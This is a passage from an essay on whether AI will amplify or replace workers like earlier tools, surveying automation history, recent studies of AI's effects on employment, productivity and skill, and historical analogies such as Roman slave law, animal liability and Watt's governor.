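Bank tellers are the usual modern example of workers who survived automation. American banks introduced cash machines in 1969 and had about 400,000 of them by 2010. The economist David Autor reported in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010. Cash machines made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and tellers spent less time counting notes and more time selling accounts and loans.

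The figures people usually quote for this mechanism are weaker evidence than they seem. *Learning by Doing* reports that between 1988 and 2004, the average urban branch went from 20 tellers to 13 while the number of urban branches grew by 43 per cent. Together, these changes imply about 7 per cent fewer tellers, so the new branches nearly made up for the loss. Cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches, because American states and Congress were also relaxing their limits on where banks could open.

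The number of tellers has since fallen, from about 560,000 in 2010 to roughly 350,000 in 2023, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Customers had started banking on their phones, and banks closed branches. A cash machine reduces the labour needed to run a branch, which is the kind of change the employment formula describes. A banking app gives people a reason not to visit the branch at all, so making branches cheaper to run no longer helps tellers.

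Telephone operators lost their jobs more suddenly. In the early twentieth century, operators connected each call by hand, and the job was one of the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the national telephone network, which let callers dial for themselves. AT&T converted cities at different times, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, could compare cities that had just switched with similar cities that had not.

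When a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The next generation of young women still found work at about the same rate as before, because growth in clerical jobs and in services such as restaurants made up for the loss. But ten years later, women who had been operators before the switch were more likely than comparable women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

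A young woman who left school after the switch could train for an office job from the start, while an experienced operator had skills that employers no longer wanted. The average effect on employment was therefore small, even though many operators suffered badly. The finding also concerns a single occupation at a time when offices and restaurants were growing, so it is less reassuring about a technology that might enter those other occupations at the same time.

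### Working horses

Horses are the clearest case of workers becoming unnecessary. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. The economic historian Gregory Clark writes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that the number of working horses in Britain peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924.

When steam railways took over long journeys, horses had more work than ever, because growing trade meant more goods to haul to and from the stations. Their work declined only when the petrol engine took over short journeys and ploughing. Like the handloom weavers, horses benefited from machines that did related tasks until a machine could do their own.

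Clark points out that there was always some wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for the horse's feed. Similarly, the economic principle of comparative advantage may guarantee people a job at some wage, but it cannot guarantee that the wage covers food and rent. People who use the principle to reassure workers about automation argue that even if machines are better at everything, people will still have work in whatever they do least badly, because using machines for that work would take them away from something more valuable. But if a machine can do a day's work for £5 and there are plenty of machines, no employer will pay a person £50 to do it.

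In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance as horses had when tractors arrived. But a horse offered little besides muscle power and some ability to follow a road, while a ploughman who lost his place to a tractor could learn to drive it, repair it or keep the farm's accounts. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of AI and young workers, credits the generality of human capability for the continued employment and rising real wages that followed earlier waves of invention.

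Unlike horses, people can also own machines, buy what the machines make and vote on how to tax the machines' owners. Horses' owners decided how many of them to breed. People's advantages could protect their incomes if work disappeared, though they would not bring the work back.

The comparison is therefore an unfair summary of what has happened to people so far, but it is a reasonable warning about a machine that can do nearly everything people do for less than they need to live on. The history of looms and tractors cannot rule out such a machine, because people stayed employed by moving to work that the machines of the time could not do.

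The tractor also shows why the word "amplify" can mislead. It amplifies the farmer, who ploughs far more land than before and still decides where to plough, but it replaces the horse the farmer used before. A machine that a company buys may amplify an employee, as the tractor does the farmer, or come closer to replacing them, as it does the horse.

### The reverse centaur

Karl Marx thought that factories had made workers serve machines. In *Capital* (1867), he wrote that a craftsman makes use of a tool, whereas in the factory "the machine makes use of him". A handloom weaver threw the shuttle at his own pace, but a worker in a weaving mill followed the pace of the looms and stepped in when a thread broke or a shuttle ran empty. In Licklider's later terms, she had lost most of the initiative and direction and kept a few tasks that the machine could not do.

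Employment figures would not show this change. A mill that hires more weavers has not replaced its workforce, but it is the owner whose power has grown. The second premise holds that the technology amplified the people doing the work, so a steady number of jobs is not enough to support it.

The writer Cory Doctorow describes a present-day version in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026). He uses "centaur" to mean a person helped by a machine, a human head on a tireless body. In a *reverse centaur*, the machine is the head and the person is the body. One of his examples is a delivery driver, who is needed because the van cannot yet carry a parcel to the door. The employer uses cameras to watch the driver's eyes and software to set the route and pace.

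Doctorow makes the same point about office work. A hospital could use an AI system to give its radiologists a second opinion on each scan. They would look again wherever the system disagreed, so they would read fewer scans a day and miss fewer tumours. Or the hospital could dismiss most of them and keep a few to approve the system's readings at high speed, mainly so that they could take the blame for its mistakes.

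One reply is that managers choose these arrangements and the technology does not require them. The radiologists in the two hospitals could be using identical software. A delivery company could let its drivers overrule the route and switch off the camera. Doctorow largely agrees, since his complaint is about who uses the technology on whom. Marx too blamed how capitalists used machinery more than the machinery itself.

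The reply is right about the software but exaggerates how free managers are. If one hospital cuts its costs by dismissing radiologists and patients cannot see the difference in quality, other hospitals will find it hard to keep theirs. Laws, unions, professional standards and the proposals to steer AI toward augmentation can change what is profitable. The reply also weakens the argument from past tools, because if managers decide whether a machine helps workers or uses them, workers cannot infer which AI will do from its resemblance to earlier machines.

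### AI and young workers in 2026

By the middle of 2026, American payroll records showed no widespread job losses from AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tracked 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and employment in the group with the most such tasks rose by about 4 per cent.

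Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The study reports this as a 19 per cent shortfall, because employment in the exposed jobs ended at 89 per cent of its earlier level instead of the 110 per cent it would have reached had it kept pace. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Firms hired fewer young workers, but young workers did not lose their jobs more often. This reverses the pattern among telephone operators, where the newcomers adapted and the experienced women suffered.

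The study also distinguished helping from replacing, using records from the AI company Anthropic that classify requests to its chatbot, Claude, by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where users mostly handed tasks over, but showed no such decline where they mostly worked with the model. This second pattern was less clear in later releases of the data.

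Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the shortfall. Exposed occupations also tend to employ graduates. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from about 18 percentage points to 9. That adjustment might remove a false signal or part of the real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 2 points in a national survey and 13 in the payroll data.

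Remote work, rather than AI, may explain why firms stopped hiring beginners. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) points out that beginners need supervision and learn by being near experienced colleagues, both of which are harder when people work from home. The jobs people can do from home are also largely those AI can affect. Software developers rank near the top on both measures and electricians near the bottom, so a researcher who looks only at AI may blame it for an effect of remote work.

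To separate the effects of AI and remote work, Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. In one comparison, when they considered each factor alone, a standard step up in an occupation's exposure to AI predicted a fall of 1.34 percentage points in junior workers' share of new hires, and the same step for remote work predicted a fall of 1.69. When they included both factors together, the predicted fall shrank to 0.41 points for AI but only to 1.42 for remote work.

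Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same adjustment on their payroll data, and most of the gap remained. They also found slower growth for young people in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and file clerks. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured, because a firm can hire a smaller share of juniors without employing fewer of them. The payroll data also run to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's data stop in 2025, and they say they do not rule out strong effects of AI.

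Timing gives some support to both sides. The Harvard economist David Deming, quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), says junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *You’re (not) Hired*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds an immediate drop in hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds after ChatGPT's release in the industries and states most exposed to AI. An immediate drop is unlikely to be due to AI alone, because few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months. But the gap in the payroll data kept widening for more than three years, well past the point of undoing the pandemic hiring boom.

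*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines whether the summer of 2026 was unusually bad for new graduates. It uses the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate and compares June, July and August with the same months in earlier years, because graduates always struggle most just after leaving college. Unemployment among new graduates did not spike, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the conclusion. The paper also finds some link between unemployment and remote work across occupations.

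These results are compatible with a real loss of jobs in exposed occupations. A graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant counts as employed in both datasets, but in a less exposed occupation. In the payroll data, growth in the less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2 per cent. Unemployment figures alone would not show whether the new jobs were as good as the ones graduates had trained for.

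Employers plan a larger role for AI than the unemployment figures indicate. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms and asked them to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some managers, chosen at random, read that the work was standardised, while the others read that it needed judgement and knowledge of the context. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both beginners and experienced staff over the next two years, with a larger reduction for beginners. Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want additional experienced staff to supervise the AI.

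The survey measures managers' intentions, which they may not act on. But it suggests that a beginner's risk depends on the tasks that come with the job. Beginners usually get the simple tasks and learn the trade by doing them. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will train beginners into the experienced workers they still want if AI does those tasks.

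## Whether people who use machines become more capable

The claim that machines make people more capable could mean that a person does better with the machine than without it, that the two together do better than the machine alone, or that the person stays better after the machine is gone. A crane driver is more capable in the first two senses, because he lifts more than he could by hand and the crane lifts nothing without him, but using it doesn't make him stronger. Similarly, a beginner who does her work with AI may finish more of it without becoming an expert. People mind this more when the ability is judgement than when it is physical strength, partly because somebody has to notice when the machine is wrong.

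### Doing a task with AI and without it

Early experiments mostly found large gains. In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing jobs, such as drafting a press release. Those with ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time, and graders preferred their work. Sida Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, finished 56 per cent faster. A later trial covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the average gain was 26 per cent, but it went mainly to junior developers, and senior ones who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

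Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 management consultants. Those who used GPT-4 completed about 12 per cent more tasks than those without AI when the work suited the model, but they were wrong more often on a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond its abilities.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out that this research tested tools that complete code or answer questions, not AI agents.

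Beginners did not always gain the most. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser, the stronger businesses improved and the weaker ones did worse. In 2023 Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month. A study of 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, summarised in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), found that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code during the ban, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Anand randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with ordinary materials. The model helped on average. Skill at getting useful answers from it and checking them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not.

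The best-known negative result comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI use on each one. Trials that count lines of code or completed tasks can overstate AI's benefit, because AI can make code longer or lead people to split one job into several. Defining the tasks beforehand avoids this problem.

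The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but it made them take 19 per cent longer, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20 per cent of their time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, so the developers had unusually little to gain from a model new to the project. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

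METR (2026) then repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR calls the data unreliable because 30 to 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Other developers declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably increased their number. The missing tasks are likely to be the ones where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true time saving is larger.

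Time per task also leaves out what happens to the code afterwards. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, cites records of 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that measures the work of engineering teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change all grew several times faster. These figures come from a vendor and include no randomised comparison, but they raise the possibility that colleagues later have to do some of the work a developer saves.

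Medicine has firmer evidence. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, which suggests the faster reading did not miss more of them. The trial did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. Of Doctorow's two imaginary hospitals, one used AI to miss fewer tumours and the other used it to employ fewer radiologists. The Swedish result suggests a hospital could do some of both.

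### Chess teams

People have teamed up with chess programs for longer than with almost any other thinking machine. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players used computers. Kasparov hoped that players would be more creative if they no longer feared tactical blunders. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in an ordinary rapid match a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov said the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

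Chess players came to call such teams centaurs, as Doctorow does. In 2005 the website Playchess held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also used computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust and which positions it should examine more deeply. Kasparov concluded in a 2010 essay that a weak player with a good method could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse method. One tournament is limited evidence for such a general conclusion, but it did show that people could still add something to a computer's play.

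Human players have had less to add since then. By 2009 a program on a mobile phone could win a tournament with a grandmaster-level score. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, trained only by playing against itself, played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, and lost none. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, people now contribute mostly through preparation. They choose openings, pay for hardware and decide which positions the programs analyse overnight. When the programs agree on a move, a player seldom has good reason to choose another, and nearly all games between leading players are now draws.

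In 2005, it was probably true that a person with a computer could beat a computer alone at chess, and people kept repeating this after the programs had improved. Nobody can date exactly when it stopped being true, because the tournaments mixed different players, programs and hardware. The claim depended on how good chess programs were at the time, so it was never a general fact about people and machines.

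### When a pair does better than the machine alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for the same effect across many kinds of work. They combined 106 experiments from between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare accuracy on one task with quality on another, they used a standardised difference called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

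g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The human-AI pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. AI therefore helped people on average, but someone who cared only about the score would have done better, on average, to use the stronger of the two alone. Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination to be quite a bit better.

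The average combines two very different results. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One research team tried the same set-up on two tasks that illustrate this. The last column below gives the score someone would get by always picking the right answer when either partner has it, assuming that the person's mistakes and the AI's are independent.

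| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Pair | Perfect choice between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

In both tasks, combining what the person and the AI could each contribute could have produced better results than either achieved alone. People classifying birds achieved most of that possible gain, but people judging hotel reviews would have scored four points higher by always accepting the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the first group could usually tell when to trust the AI, while the second group, who were barely better than chance, had little basis for overruling it. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

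The type of work also mattered. Pairs lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. Only three experiments assigned each partner a separate part of the job in advance. The meta-analysis is therefore mainly evidence about people checking a machine's answers, which may not be a good way to divide the work.

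It also leaves out jobs that the AI could not attempt alone. A program that spots growths in the bowel cannot steer the camera, so a doctor using the program obviously does better than the program alone. In an Italian-led trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, one such program raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. Many tools can do only part of a task, and comparing a person using the machine with the machine alone is interesting only when the machine can do the whole task.

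A language model can diagnose a written case by itself. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors scored 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent with their usual resources, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The researchers wrote the model's instructions when they tested it alone, so part of the gap may come from their skill at writing them. The cases were also written summaries, whereas a doctor at a bedside has to find out what belongs in the summary. Training may not close the gap, since doctors in another trial who had taken a course in using AI were still misled by its errors.

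### Writing and calculators

The worry that a tool will weaken its user is much older than computers. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells how the god Theuth offered writing to Thamus, the king of Egypt, as a cure for forgetfulness. Thamus replied that people would stop exercising their memories and rely on marks outside themselves. They would also seem wise when they weren't, because they would have read a great deal without being taught.

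Thamus predicted that people would lose a skill by not practising it and would not realise how little they knew. Few people today can recite an epic, so he may have been right about memory. But writing preserved his complaint, through Plato, and the loss matters less when books are always at hand. Socrates also objected that a reader cannot question a written text. A pupil can question a chatbot, so it might be a better teacher than a scroll if she asks it for explanations, not just answers.

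Researchers spent decades testing whether calculators weaken pupils' maths skills. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept their pencil-and-paper skills, and that pupils of average ability improved them. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine, when long use seemed to hold pupils back. In 2003, Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found the clearest gains where pupils had calculators in both lessons and tests. Using calculators in lessons generally did no harm when the tests didn't allow them.

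These findings are good evidence that a tool can take over a mental task without harming the user's education. They apply only partly to AI, because a pupil with a calculator still has to work out whether to multiply or divide, whereas she can give a language model the whole problem.

### What learners can do once the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether nearly a thousand pupils learned more mathematics when they practised with GPT-4. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a Turkish high school, in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils used an ordinary chat version, some used a tutor version that its designers had told to protect learning by giving hints, and some practised without AI. Practice scores were 48 per cent higher with the ordinary version and 127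 per cent higher with the tutor than without AI. In a test without AI, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without it. The tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the test than pupils who had practised without AI.

The pupils took the test in the same session as the practice, so the trial does not show how long the disadvantage lasts. It also covers only one school and an old model. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, much as Thamus feared readers would. The developers in METR's study also overestimated their speed.

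The problem persisted with a newer model. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve fraction problems, some with help from GPT-5, and removed the AI without warning for the last three. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent for people who had worked without it, and skipped nearly twice as many.

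This first experiment had a flaw. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants could reach three by copying from the AI, so the AI group may have kept more people who were bad at fractions. They repeated the experiment with a test beforehand, and 585 people remained in the analysis. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The result about performance is therefore better supported than the one about giving up.

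In the repeat, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in ways the earlier test missed. The simplest explanation is that people who copied answers missed the practice the others got, since a quarter of an hour is too short for anyone to lose the ability to do fractions.

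In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent (InfoQ, 2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assisted group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

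Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they had used the AI. Four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. Two had the AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code, and scored 86 per cent. These groups are far too small to rank the methods, but the results fit what Bastani and Liu found with larger samples. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and, Shen and Tamkin think, learned by fixing them. If so, a tool that prevents errors also removes some practice in catching them.

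Schools and firms will find it hard to tell whether using AI is changing people's skills without running an experiment. In pilot work for *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap cannot be attributed to AI.

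### Whether experts lose skills they already have

People had long suspected that pilots who rely on the autopilot lose their skills, which is different from failing to learn them. In the first prominent study of experts and AI, published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI detection. In about 1,400 examinations done without AI, the share that found an adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres introduced it to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

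Doctors who get used to an on-screen box around each growth may search less actively without it. But the study did not randomly assign examinations to be done with or without AI, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Sánchez calls the finding a signal, not a demonstrated effect.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before using AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent without it again. After adjustment for differences between patients, the last figure was about the same as the first. Experienced doctors' rates hardly changed,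 at 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent.

The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the examinations without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the AI, so perhaps they never relied on it. But the Norwegian study is too small to settle the matter. Its margin of error for experienced doctors allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

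There is also some evidence of lasting improvement. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI did better in later examinations, though the study looked back at the records of only six doctors. In a larger study, of the game of Go, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professional players since 1950 and found that the quality of their decisions rose after programs began to beat the best humans. These later players had learned from programs beforehand but had no help from them during the games. Some of the gain may be memorised openings.

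### What the second premise needs

The premise that earlier technologies amplified people means both that a person got a larger effect from the same effort and that the work still needed the person. The first is often true of AI. The evidence is strong for finding cancers and adenomas in images and good for short writing tasks. It is unsettled for experienced programmers, although the newest data lean towards a gain. Whether the work still needs the person depends on how good the machine is at the whole task. People improved the result when they judged better than the machine or did a part that it could not do, but they made the result worse when they checked a machine that was better at the task than they were. The work can stop needing the person even though the tool looks the same to its user, as happened in chess.

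Most of these studies suggest that people who use AI to get answers don't become more capable of working without it, though the argument from past tools doesn't require that they do. Wiles and colleagues, whom Shen and Tamkin cite, gave consultants with no technical training AI help with data science. They called the effect an exoskeleton because the consultants lost their new abilities when they lost the AI. That is enough for someone who only needs the analysis done, but someone who is supposed to supervise the machine has to be able to recognise a bad analysis without its help.

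## Slaves, animals and automatic machines as instruments that acted by themselves

The first premise of the argument from past tools, that people directed earlier technologies as a carpenter directs a hammer, has long had exceptions. Slaves, sheepdogs, steam-engine governors and autopilots all acted by themselves and took over some of the direction, and their owners had to decide what would happen when the results were bad.

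### Aristotle's living tools

In *Politics* (about 350 BC), Aristotle divides instruments into lifeless and living ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the look-out man is a living one. He counts slaves as living instruments that belong to their master. He writes that if every instrument could do its own work, "obeying or anticipating the will of others", and shuttles wove by themselves, master craftsmen would not need servants and masters would not need slaves.

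Aristotle's self-weaving shuttle both amplifies the master's ability to produce cloth and replaces the servant, as the power loom later did. The phrase "obeying or anticipating" raises the question of agency. A shuttle that obeys starts when somebody tells it to, but one that anticipates has to work out what its owner wants before he asks, so it takes over part of the initiative. In William Ellis's translation, Aristotle has the tool act "from a preconception of its master's will", but he does not discuss what happens if the preconception is wrong.

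The passage also treats a person as an instrument. Aristotle believed that some people were slaves by nature because they could follow reasoning but not reason for themselves. He reports that others thought slavery unnatural and unjust, and he concedes that nature often gives slaves the bodies or the souls of free people. His own examples also count against his view. A look-out has to notice a rock that the pilot has not seen and judge that it matters. He says that rich masters leave their households to stewards while they pursue philosophy or politics. A steward, often a slave himself, could not run a household without reasoning.

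At one point Aristotle calls the slave a living but separate part of the master's body, which makes the slave an extension much like Kapp's axe. But slaves, unlike parts of the body, had plans of their own. They ran away, and in 73 BC Spartacus began a revolt that grew to tens of thousands of people. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but the mathematician Norbert Wiener later said that these two demands cannot both be fully met.

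Slaves were people, not technologies, so a defender of the first premise can rightly reply that it was never about them. The premise then covers only lifeless tools, and anyone who uses it to predict what AI will do has to show that AI decides as little as those tools do. An AI agent that receives a goal and works out how to reach it is more like the steward than the shuttle in this respect.

### Roman law on the dealings of slaves

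Roman masters let slaves run shops, command ships and borrow money. A slave could not legally own anything, but his master could set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for him to manage as if it were his. Anyone who lent to a slave needed to know who would repay the loan. The jurist Gaius answered this question in a textbook of the second century AD, which Edward Poste translated as *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law* (1904).

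How much the master owed depended on how far he had involved himself. If he had told the slave to make the deal, he owed the whole debt, because the lender had relied on his credit and not the slave's. He also owed all of it if he had put the slave in charge of a ship or shop and the debt arose from that business. If he only knew that the slave was trading with the fund, he had to share the capital and profits of the business with the other creditors, in proportion to what the slave owed each of them. If he had not consented, he owed whatever he had gained from the deal, and beyond that only what the fund contained.

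Gaius gives the example of a slave who borrows 10,000 sesterces from Titius, uses 5,000 to pay his master's debts and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the first 5,000 in full. He is liable for the other 5,000 only up to the value of the fund, after subtracting anything the slave owes him. If the fund holds 3,000 and the slave owes his master 1,000, Titius gets back 7,000 and loses 3,000.

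The fund therefore worked a little like a limited company. A master could let a slave make decisions that the master would never hear about, while usually risking no more than a known sum. The fund could include another slave, who worked for the first. The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital version for robots, which current liability law does not provide.

If a slave stole something or assaulted somebody, the master could either pay the damages or surrender the slave to the victim. Gaius thought it unjust for a slave's misdeed to cost the master more than the slave was worth. If the master sold the slave, the buyer became liable, and if the master freed him, the victim could sue the freed man directly. A tool such as a hammer can't be sued, so in this respect the law treated the wrong as the slave's own, even though it also treated him as property.

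Most of these rules also applied to sons under their father's authority, so Gaius was describing the law of dependants rather than of tools. The rules still show that owners and lenders expected slaves to make deals on their own judgement, and that this was common enough for each situation to have its own named remedy. A master who put a slave in charge of a shop kept the profits and decided how much he would risk, but he did not direct the work.

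### Working animals and dangerous animals

Under English common law, a keeper's liability for his animal depended on what he should have expected it to do. Someone who kept a tiger had to pay for any injury it caused, however strong the cage, because everyone knows that tigers are dangerous. A dog's keeper who had not been careless had to pay only if he knew that this particular dog was likely to bite. In *May v Burdett* (1846), a man who knew that his monkey bit people had to pay a woman it had bitten, although she had not claimed that he was negligent. Unlike the Roman rules on contracts, the common-law rule made the person who chose to keep the animal liable regardless of what he had told it to do. Statutes have since changed the rule in many places, especially for dogs.

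Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *The New Breed* (2021) that animals are a better comparison for robots than humans are. People have used oxen for their strength, pigeons to carry messages and dolphins to find underwater mines, because each could do something people could not. Darling expects robots, too, to be most useful when they add abilities people lack. She also points out that animals make their own decisions, but we usually hold their owners responsible. Medieval European courts sometimes put pigs on trial for killing children, and she treats this as a warning against blaming robots for what their makers and owners do.

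A sheepdog makes many decisions itself. The shepherd whistles for it to circle the flock clockwise or anticlockwise, come closer or lie down. The dog judges how near it can go before the sheep scatter, and watches for any ewe about to bolt. On a hillside it may gather sheep that the shepherd cannot see. Its skill comes from the way wolves stalk and chase prey, though breeders have mostly removed the killing. The dog is born with the urge to chase, and the shepherd has to train it to stop.

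The comparison with animals fits a language model less well than it fits a robot that crawls through pipes. A language model learns from human writing and does work that people do, such as drafting letters, so it does not mainly supply abilities that people lack. The common-law rule also relies on long experience with animals. Keepers know how tigers behave because tigers have hardly changed in recorded history, whereas developers replace their models within months. A fault in one model can appear wherever a copy is running, while a bad-tempered dog bites only the people near it. A developer, a company and a user may also each control part of what an AI agent does, whereas a dog usually has one keeper.

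These objections weaken Darling's prediction about work more than her view of responsibility. That view requires only that some person chose to use a thing that acts by itself, which remains true of AI even if it is hard to decide which person should pay.

### Watt's governor

Slaves and animals could act by themselves because they were alive. Machines that corrected their own operation became common with the steam engine. An engine that drives a mill speeds up when some of the machinery stops and slows down when it starts again, so somebody had to keep adjusting the steam valve. In 1788 James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton adapted a device from windmills, the centrifugal governor, to do this automatically:

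1. The engine turns an upright spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms.
2. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and rise.
3. The rising arms move a collar on the spindle, and levers connected to the collar partly close the steam valve.
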